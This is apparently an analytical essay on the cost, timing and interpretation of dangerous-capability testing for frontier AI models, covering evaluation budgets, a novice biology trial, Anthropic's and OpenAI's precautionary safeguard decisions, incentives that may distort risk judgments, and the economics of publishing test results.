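The cost of testing also tends to grow. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Over the same period, the price of any given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Running the best model can cost more even as prices fall because the newest models are larger and produce far more text as they reason. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

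If the cost of testing for dangerous abilities rose as fast as benchmark costs, a programme that costs $600,000 this year would cost between $1.8 million and $10.8 million next year. That range is only a rough guide. Gundlach and colleagues studied three benchmarks, none about dangerous abilities, and found that average costs on one stayed about flat. Falling prices for existing abilities also help attackers. An attack that takes $1,000 of computing today might take $100 to $200 in a year. A developer that tests only with as much computing as attackers can afford on release day will have to test again as prices fall.

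A large company can afford these sums. Running the $30,000 set of exercises on four versions of a model, with five set-ups each, would cost $600,000, around 1% of a training run costing $50 million to $100 million. Training the model further to make it dangerous may cost more than the tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and a developer that wants to match such an attacker in full would have to be ready to spend on that scale.

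### Staff and secure places to test

People have to design the exercises, build the tools, watch the runs and work out why the model failed, which is slow even when the runs are automatic. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on tasks they failed, agents broke explicit instructions in their final answer more than 60% of the time. Some may have done the hard part but given the answer in the wrong form. An automatic scorer would count that as a failure, but a person reading the record might see an ability an attacker could use.

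The Frontier Model Forum describes developers hiring outside specialists for the harder assessments, and some add reviewers to check the methods and conclusions. Most keep the people who test a model separate from those who build it. This makes the results more trustworthy, but the company can't simply borrow its engineers when a test runs late.

Tests of dangerous abilities also need a secure environment. A hacking test that shows what a model can really do needs working attack tools and realistic targets, and the developer has to keep the model from reaching anything outside the test. Containment takes more work as the test becomes more realistic. Long attempts are also harder to run, because the environment has to stay up for hours or days without a fault that spoils the result.

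A good test is expensive to build, even before anyone runs it. METR (2026) estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Models often beat the human experts on such benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps a developer rule anything out. The developer then has to pay for a harder test or a study with human volunteers.

### What six extra weeks could cost

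Delay may well cost a developer more than all of this, but that cost is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a Capabilities Index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median stay at the top of the index was about seven weeks. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year.

Suppose a developer has a model that would take the top score on release, and spends six more weeks testing it than its competitors would. The best score rises by about 1.6 to 1.7 points on average in that time (6/52 of the yearly rise of 14 to 15 points). If the model would have led for the median seven weeks from its original release date, it now leads for one. Half of all stays at the top were shorter than seven weeks, so there is a fair chance that a competitor would overtake the model before its release.

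Whether the delays add up depends on whether the extra testing holds up work on the next model. If the company keeps building the next model during each six-week delay, it stays six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, however many models it releases. If each delay also postpones the start of the next model, four releases put it 24 weeks behind, or between six and seven points on the index. The company can keep much of the delay from accumulating by giving testing its own staff and computers, so that it doesn't compete with training the next model.

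The example doesn't show how many sales the developer would lose. Customers also choose a model for its price, its reliability and how well it works with their existing software, and many wouldn't notice a difference of 1.7 points. Some would keep using the developer's previous model until the new one arrived and then switch, so part of the income would be delayed rather than lost. But a customer who signs a long contract with a competitor during those six weeks may not return for years. To estimate the loss, the developer would need to know how much more it would have earned with the new model than with the old one, and how many customers would leave and not return.

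Competitors' schedules also matter, unless a law makes everyone wait. According to NDTV, the Japanese news group Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026. NDTV puts the number from the big American developers at 10 to 12 or more. Many of these were small updates or cheaper variants that would not have drawn any customers away from a rival. Still, a developer that takes six weeks longer has to expect competitors to launch several models in that time.

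### How long developers test

OpenAI is the best-known case of a company shortening its safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the testing period at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change reckless. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

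The number of days is only a rough measure of how hard a company tested. Testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4, and they can now reuse some of them. Automation also saves time. The software behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading attempts over hundreds of virtual machines. A company may also have started testing long before its final version was ready. But if testers have less than a week and find something odd on the fourth day, they have little time to work out whether the test was faulty or they had missed an ability.

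METR wrote in February 2026 that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. This matches the days or weeks the Frontier Model Forum gives for most tests. The six extra weeks in the example above would therefore be a large addition to the usual schedule.

Money can't shorten every test. A company can run a thousand attempts at once on a thousand machines, but no single attempt will finish sooner. At the speed of the Opus 4.6 run, an attempt that used two billion tokens would last more than eight days. If a broken tool made it fail, the testers would have to start again.

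### The biology trial

Laboratory studies with human volunteers take far longer. The biggest so far on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Its results appeared on 18 February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the ordinary internet or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

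AI made no clear difference to the main result. Of the volunteers with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, against 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the other procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

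So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for 19% of the internet group to complete them, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the standard formula calls for about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and the trial had about 77 in each. The volunteers may also have got less out of the models than they could have, since they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

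The available models changed during the trial. The volunteers only got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By the time the results came out, developers had released the November 2025 models that made much better use of long attempts in AISI's hacking tests. A company that had delayed releasing one of the original models for this trial would have waited almost eight months from the first session, and the result would have covered a mixture of models because the volunteers could switch between them.

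Better planning could save only some of that time, because cells take time to grow and novices need weeks to fail, learn and try again. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors, says the trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of good staff, particularly people who can organise them. METR expects future trials to go faster now that the team has done one.

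METR proposes to stop expecting a trial for each model. Companies would keep using quick tests before every release, and separate teams would run large trials perhaps twice a year to check how well the quick tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. In this case the quick tests were poor predictors. Mid-2025 models beat experts on written biology tests but gave novices modest help at most. METR accepts that the plan works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with public weights, and if a few months at higher risk are tolerable.

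### Ways to cut the bill

A developer can make strict testing cheaper and faster, but most of the savings weaken the evidence in some way.

The developer can start testing while the model is still in training. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this gives a company more time to plan safeguards, and it may reduce the total amount of testing. The developer might run the full set of forty exercises on a snapshot of the model six weeks before release, then repeat ten of them on the final version. If the scores on those ten haven't changed, it has some reason to think the rest haven't either, but it would miss an improvement confined to the other thirty. Very early snapshots are less useful, because a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may fail for that reason alone. Testing every snapshot takes too much compute, and for small models it can take more than the initial training.

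Another way to save compute and time is to screen models with a short benchmark and reserve the deeper tests for those that look close to a threshold. Ndzomga shortens benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail don't help to tell them apart. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter tests still ranked agents in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more, but they were much worse at predicting actual scores. In one set of comparisons, the share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% to 54%.

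That trade-off suits someone compiling a league table, but it is riskier for a developer with a capability threshold, whose decision depends on the score itself. The method also drops the tasks that most earlier models failed. These are often the ones a tester most needs to watch, because a model that had just learned to do something dangerous might show it there first. The developer could keep the shortened set for screening and add back the hardest tasks, though this would use some of the compute saved.

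Testers can also stop attempts that look hopeless. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts from the first part of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, and ends the run once the prediction is confident enough. This could save a lot of money on the longest tests. But the successes it is most likely to miss are late ones, like those AISI found only after 10 million tokens. A predictor trained on older models may also stop attempts in which a newer model would have recovered. To check for missed successes, the developer can let a random sample of the attempts predicted to fail run to the end and count how many succeed. If 300 of them run on and all fail, the developer can be fairly confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than 1% of such attempts would have succeeded.

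AISI is developing ways to use runs with smaller budgets to forecast how a model would perform with a large one. The steady gain from each doubling of the budget makes this look feasible, at least in hacking. The forecast would be wrong if performance levelled off or suddenly improved just beyond the tested range, so the developer would still need a few full-length attempts to check it.

Developers can save money and time by using one helpful-only version of a model for all the tests. This doesn't weaken the evidence if the version is made from the model about to be released, but reusing one made from an earlier snapshot or last year's model does. Developers can also reuse expensive studies. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large attack simulations from time to time and applying the findings to comparable models. The developer then has to show that its new model is comparable, usually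 with the cheaper benchmarks whose reliability the large study was meant to check.

The largest saving in time comes from releasing the model before the detailed tests are finished. According to the Forum, some developers put safeguards in place that should be strong enough for any plausible result, then continue testing while a limited group of customers uses the model. The safeguards are then already in place if the tests reveal a dangerous ability, though they will have been an unnecessary burden if the tests find nothing. But the company has to judge correctly how strong the safeguards need to be before it knows what the model can do.

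## Acting on an inconclusive result

Even a developer that tests rigorously will sometimes finish without knowing whether its model is over a capability threshold. It still has to decide whether to release the model and how closely to guard it. A competitor that treats an equally inconclusive result as a pass can release its model without extra safeguards.

### When a developer can't rule the danger out

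If a strict developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it acts as if the model has. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then had to put the next level of safeguards in place and check that the model didn't also need the level above that.

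Anthropic expected inconclusive results to matter for more than a few weeks. In a footnote, it allowed for a "substantial period" in which nothing showed that a model was close to the threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the danger.

After an inconclusive result, following the rule might require a company to add a filter or withdraw a whole product, depending on whether the safeguards already exist. If they weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for sensitive subjects. If those weren't good enough, it had promised to withdraw the model from customers, or delete the weights if it couldn't protect them. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was adequate.

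Some developers also set an early-warning score below the threshold. In the invented set of forty hacking exercises with a cut-off of twenty, a developer might treat a model scoring under twelve as clearly below the threshold and decide that one scoring between twelve and nineteen needs more testing or stronger safeguards. This gap leaves a margin for error and gives the developer time to build safeguards before a model certainly needs them.

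Anthropic used two thresholds on a pair of long virology exercises. A score below 50% counted towards ruling the danger out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Two thresholds represent the evidence more accurately than one, but the developer still needs a rule for what to do if the further evaluation is also unclear.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

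The earlier comparison of light and strict testing assumed that neither raised false alarms, but a developer that treats doubtful results as dangerous will raise many. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a strict test used this way catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that a light test catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

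| | Strict test | Light test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 19 | 12 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 24 | 4 |
| Harmless models cleared | 56 | 76 |

The strict test avoids seven misses but causes 20 more false alarms. It is the better choice if seven misses cost more than 20 false alarms, which means that one miss has to cost more than about 2.9 false alarms (20 ÷ 7). Counting each false alarm as one unit of cost, the totals are:

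| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Total cost of strict test | Total cost of light test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 28 |
| 10 | 34 | 84 |
| 100 | 124 | 804 |

If a false alarm means an unnecessary filter on some biology questions and a miss means that a novice gets real help with a biological weapon, a miss is surely far more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. The strict test is therefore clearly better for society as a whole.

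The stricter test may not be the better choice for the company itself. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, but the company bears only 2% of that harm because most of the victims would be outsiders. The company bears all the harm from a false alarm. For the company, a miss is then only as bad as two false alarms, and the light test looks better, with a loss of 20 against 26, even to careful and honest staff.

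Whether the strict test is worthwhile also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only two models in 100 were dangerous, a miss would have to be at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the strict test. That is one reason for a developer to use quick comparisons on plainly weak models and reserve the strict test for those near a threshold.

A developer that follows the strict rule also has to accept that most of its alarms will be false. The strict test flags 43 models, of which 24 are harmless, while the light test flags 16, of which four are harmless. People who hear repeated warnings and never see any harm may stop listening, even though the warnings were sensible. But a pass from the strict developer is much stronger evidence of safety. One in 57 of the models it clears is dangerous, compared with about one in ten of those the light test clears.

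In the example we know which models are dangerous, but a real developer often never finds out. If it puts strong safeguards on a model and nothing bad happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply its rule to Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tested most heavily for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.

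| Test | Lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology exercise 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology exercise 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Written questions on biological weapons | Worrying if the model matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

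In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

That seems right, because the trial was too small to support a confident pass. Anthropic gives each average a margin of 13 percentage points, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 if the two averages are off in opposite directions. But every plan contained at least one critical failure, so a high score did not mean the plan would work.

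Other evidence was also mixed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, who spent three days testing the models, thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but found that it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. On the written questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Anthropic's previous models, though the company considered the marking unreliable.

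Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out" the danger, and released Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, as a "precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 without them, although both of that model's virology scores were also above the rule-out line. So even with two written lines, the company had to use its overall judgment to decide how much each test counted, taking into account Sonnet 4's lower ratio in the planning trial and more modest improvement over its predecessor.

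The restrictions on Opus 4 were fairly narrow. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the addition of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block certain material on biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security to make the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

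Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. It expected the classifiers to add only "moderate" computing costs. In 2026, it said the cost of the whole package had been reasonable. It did not quantify lost sales or user frustration, though its policy had estimated that security at this level would occupy roughly 5–10% of employees.

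Preparation probably made the decision easier. After testing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to give its next leading model extra protection whether or not tests showed a need for it. Much of that work was done by the time the Opus 4 results came back unclear, so Anthropic could treat the model as dangerous without delaying its release for months.

Anthropic left open the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than nine months later, it still couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model was on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's next safety policy, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could not make a good enough case that the risk was low, but had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either.

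### OpenAI's precautionary decisions

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In its system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to treat the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It added monitoring of conversations on dangerous biology and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A month later, still without definitive evidence, OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.

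OpenAI extended the approach to hacking on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level and offered fuller access to vetted security professionals. Much of the burden therefore fell on people doing legitimate defensive work, who often need the same skills as attackers.

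GPT-5.3-Codex came about seven months after ChatGPT agent, which shows how little time a developer may have to settle one doubt before a newer model raises another. The decision about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a different danger, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT agent had been over its threshold.

In all these cases the developer released the model. It could treat the model as dangerous when test results were inconclusive and still sell most of what it had built, because filters, monitoring and vetted access removed only a small part of the product. These decisions are good evidence that a company can follow the strict rule when the consequences are moderate. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if an inconclusive result meant no release at all.

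### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) describes its assessment of biological weapons risk as being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high.

Some invented numbers show how a test can stop being useful in this way. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass a written biology exam 99% of the time. A few years ago, a harmless model might have passed 10% of the time. Even harmless models now know a lot of biology, so suppose they pass 90% of the time.

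| | When 10% of harmless models pass | When 90% of harmless models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model which fails is dangerous | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 71% | 22% |
| Share of all models that fail | 72% | 8% |

The exam is very useful in the first column because either result changes the developer's estimate substantially. In the second, a failure is still reassuring, but hardly any model fails. A pass raises the estimate only from 20% to 22%, so the developer usually learns almost nothing from the exam.

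One test of Opus 4 was a set of virology questions with images. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic had decided that a model matching them would reach the threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under its ordinary safeguards, had already beaten the experts, so the company called the test saturated and gave it little weight.

The laboratory trial with novices suggests that Anthropic was right to discount its models' passing the expert score, since high scores on written tests did not translate into much practical help. But Anthropic should not have treated the expert score as a threshold in the first place. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that it set a threshold and then decided the threshold didn't matter after its models crossed it.

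Harder tests are the obvious response to an inconclusive result, but they are slow, and Anthropic found that the evidence was still ambiguous even after a large laboratory trial it had supported.

A developer's rule for handling doubt matters more as inconclusive results become more common. When results are clear, a company that applies safeguards unless a model is proven safe acts the same as one that applies them only if a model is proven dangerous. When most results are unclear, the first company has to safeguard nearly every advanced model and the second hardly any. The more careful company then bears the burden of its rule continually, with no end date.

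Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made it less persuasive. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and other companies to act, but it could report only that it wasn't sure. Karnofsky calls the same problem a "grey zone" and thinks companies may be in it for a long time. He expects that a company that stopped work there on its own would appear to be raising a false alarm.

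He may be right about how people would react, but "we can't show that this is safe" is still useful information. In the 100-model example, 44% of the models that the strict test flags are dangerous, and a regulator could reasonably act on that. But such a warning persuades only people who already accept that a sizeable chance of disaster is reason enough to act, and many officials and competitors want proof.

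### Do heavy consequences distort the evidence?

Karnofsky argues that the old policy also had a bad effect inside Anthropic. At the thresholds above the one in question for Opus 4, the company would probably have had to protect its model weights against state-backed attacks. He saw no plausible way to do that in the time available without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect was much the same. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years.

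Declaring that a model had crossed one of them would therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky thinks it would have brought little public benefit, since others would have carried on. Everyone judging the evidence knew this. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

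The calculation above shows how this could happen even to a developer that reasons honestly. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 50 units. If a false alarm leads to a filter, with a loss of one unit, the total loss is 74 for the strict test and 404 for the light test. If a false alarm leads to a long pause, with a loss of 30 units, the totals are 770 and 520. The light test now looks better because false alarms lead to a larger loss, although the models and tests are the same. The developer also has to pause when an alarm is correct, which gives it another reason to dislike a test that flags 43 models instead of 16.

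Karnofsky describes how a developer can run the strict test and then find good reasons why each worrying result doesn't count. It might say that the task was unrealistic, that the model had seen the answers, or that the score was a fluke. This is harder to detect than choosing a weaker test, because any of these reasons may be true.

The Opus 4 tests offer a suggestive comparison. Anthropic refused to count a score inside its own acceptable range as a pass for the lower threshold, where the safeguards were nearly ready. It was more willing to discount worrying results for the next threshold up. On one of six computational biology tasks, half of the two new models' outputs were above the lower warning line, and on another a substantial number were. Anthropic noted that models could score well on some of the tasks by finding answers in the scientific literature, and concluded that both models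 were still far from the danger.

On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 scored 45% on average, close to the previous model's 41%. It scored 81% when only the best of its 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic used the average, reasoning that an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic treated the creative biology score as only weak evidence. The higher threshold was also much further away, since it concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. One outside expert, who spent two days testing for this level of danger, found Opus 4 similar to an earlier model that was far below it. The comparison is therefore consistent with Karnofsky's account but doesn't prove it. An outsider with only the published results couldn't tell whether Anthropic had interpreted them fairly or leniently, and the people who interpreted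 them might not be able to either.

Karnofsky is not neutral, since he had pushed for the new policy for about a year and the claim that the old one distorted judgment helps his case. But he was also admitting something uncomfortable about his own employer, and the incentive he describes is plausible. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, accept it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their agreement supports the logic but is not independent evidence of what happened inside the company.

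Removing the consequences of finding a dangerous ability removes the temptation to misread the evidence, but it may also remove the reason for gathering it. In the 100-model example, the strict test is worth its cost only because the developer acts on the 19 dangerous models it catches. A developer that would release all 100 on the same terms whatever it found could save money by running the light test, or no test at all.

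Williams and Freund argue that a promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for the company's reputation, because people would have seen it break its word. They doubt that there would be the same reaction if the company admitted an unacceptable risk in a report and then justified releasing the model anyway. They still came to view Anthropic's change of policy favourably on balance, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

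Karnofsky answers that most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly committed to a goal, and that fear of a pause was never what made people work hard. Missing the goal would be embarrassing and would show up in performance reviews. He credits this pressure with getting Anthropic to build far more robust classifiers than it otherwise would have.

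That example only partly answers the objection. It is about building safeguards, and a company that works hard to meet a public goal for safeguards won't necessarily work hard to discover that it needs more. The classifiers also came from a threshold that had consequences. Anthropic needed the protections in place to release a model it couldn't clear, and it was able to build them in time.

This suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. An unclear result could trigger measures that the developer has already prepared and can reverse, such as filters or vetted access, while a clear one would trigger heavier ones. False alarms would then cause little enough disruption for the developer to tolerate 24 of them, and its testers would still have a reason to look for the 19 dangerous models. The Opus 4 decision worked roughly like this.

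The approach fails for a danger that filters can't contain, such as a model whose weights would be disastrous in the hands of a hostile state. If nothing short of a pause would be enough, a less burdensome response to an unclear result leaves the danger in place, while a pause brings back the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

In that case, who judges the evidence matters a great deal. At Anthropic, one team tested Opus 4 and another criticised the findings, but the final decision belonged to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Even honest executives have a strong interest in their company's models falling below the capability threshold. Giving the judgment to a third-party evaluator with full access to the results would reduce that pressure without making the consequences any lighter, provided the evaluator didn't depend on the company for its next contract.

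## Publishing the results: effects on reputation

If a developer publishes its worst-case results, readers will compare them with those of rivals that tested less strictly, and stricter testing tends to find more capability. In the invented set of forty hacking exercises, the first team got six solutions and the second got twenty-seven from the same model. If two companies built equally capable models and published those two scores, most readers would think the careful company had made the more dangerous one.

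### Why the careful developer looks worse

The invented example of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, illustrates how large this effect might be. The strict test flags 43 models and clears 57, while the light test flags 16 and clears 84. Suppose that half of all developers use the strict test, half use the light one, and their models are equally dangerous on average. Unless readers know which test a developer used, they have to average over both tests and can't give the verdict the right weight.

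| Verdict | Chance of danger if the reader knows the test | Chance of danger if the reader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test flags the model | 44% | 53% |
| Light test flags the model | 75% | 53% |
| Strict test clears the model | 2% | 6% |
| Light test clears the model | 10% | 6% |

The strict developer's reputation suffers whether its models are flagged or cleared, because an uninformed reader overestimates their danger in both cases. The light developer's reputation benefits in both cases, because the reader underestimates the danger of its models. Averaged over all their models, the reader puts the chance of danger at 26% for the strict developer and 14% for the light one, while the true figure is 20% for both.

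That reader is also unusually sophisticated, since he handles the probabilities correctly and lacks only one fact. A reader who only counts warnings will see 43 from one company and 16 from the other.

### What each audience can tell

Customers notice when a model refuses a reasonable request, but few can judge a biology evaluation. A bank that learns a model is very good at hacking may take this as a reason for caution or as a recommendation, because the model can also find flaws in the bank's own software. Investors face the same ambiguity, since a warning about a dangerous ability is often also a sign that the company has built something valuable.

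Governments depend less on what companies publish, because they can ask for confidential results or test the model themselves, as AISI does. This helps only if they have the staff to do it. Outside researchers have the skill to allow for differences in testing, but published reports often leave out the details they need.

A company's own staff are in the best position to judge its published results, because they can find out which tests the company skipped and how managers reacted to a bad result. A flattering report therefore won't impress them much. Recruits know little more than other outsiders unless they have friends at the company.

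### The argument that silence gives companies away

Economists argue that if buyers treat a company's silence about its test results as bad news, companies with good results will publish them and the rest will have to follow. This pressure to publish ought to help careful developers.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller does best by stating the true number, even if he has no competitors.

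Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a short proof for a seller who can hide information but not misreport it. Write *θ* for the product's quality, *x* for everything the seller knows and *r*(*x*) for what he chooses to report. He could always have reported everything, so his chosen report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high:

E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[*θ* | *x*], for every *x*

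But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so both sides have the same average, E[*θ*]. Since the left side is never lower than the right, the two must always be equal. The seller therefore gains nothing by hiding anything.

If this worked for AI, the developer with the safest model would publish its test results first. Readers would then think worse of the companies that had not published, so the safest of those would publish too, and this would continue until only the worst had published nothing. Strict testing would be an advantage because it would give a company convincing results to publish.

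However, the argument needs strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, and several look doubtful for AI testing.

One is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check easily, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An auditor with the records could fairly easily check the claim "We gave the model ten attempts at each exercise", but "The model does not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon" is much harder to check, like the doctor's claim. Developers also use different tests, so even two honest scores may not be comparable.

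The argument also assumes that every seller knows the quality of its own product. A developer that hasn't tested its model properly doesn't know how dangerous it is, and outsiders can't always tell whether a developer doesn't know or is hiding what it knows. Suppose that half of the 100 models go through a perfect test and the other half aren't tested. The tests show that 40 models are harmless, and their developers publish this. Of the 60 models without published results, 20 are dangerous, so a reader should put the chance that any one of them is dangerous at about 33%. A developer whose test found a dangerous ability stays silent, because publishing the result would raise that estimate to 100% for its model.

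If companies test only ten of the 100 models, the figure for models without results falls to about 22%, barely above the 20% for all 100. So the less other companies test, the less a company with bad results loses by withholding them. Milgrom rules this out in his proof by assuming that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something.

Audiences may not take a company's silence as bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), about companies that are unsure what their audience wants, cites a finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Customers might similarly trust a famous AI company without seeing its test results.

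Publishing results can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others. An AI developer whose model was slightly safer than its rivals' might have similar reasons not to draw attention to the dangerous capabilities that all their models shared.

A promise to publish everything can also discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that in their model a seller tests and publishes if disclosure is voluntary, and avoids testing only if it must disclose what it finds. Dranove and Jin apply the idea to a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to report them all. A developer that promises to publish every dangerous-capability score is in much the same position, unless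 it also promises how hard it will test.

Sellers who choose their own tests tend to choose uninformative ones. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market. The usual announcement that a model "did not reach the threshold" is a pass/fail result, so the strict developer gets no credit from it for using a harder test.

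### The row over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason in its system card, which Trent quotes in *Anthropic's Mythos*. It instead offered the model to selected organisations to use for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

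According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company reported that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in widely used software, 99% of them not yet fixed. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Anthropic could not control the attention that its Claude Mythos announcement drew. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* describes an alarmed column by Thomas Friedman that reached millions of New York Times readers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that he felt people had been "played" to some extent. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,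 Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" by AI companies that distracts from the harm they already do.

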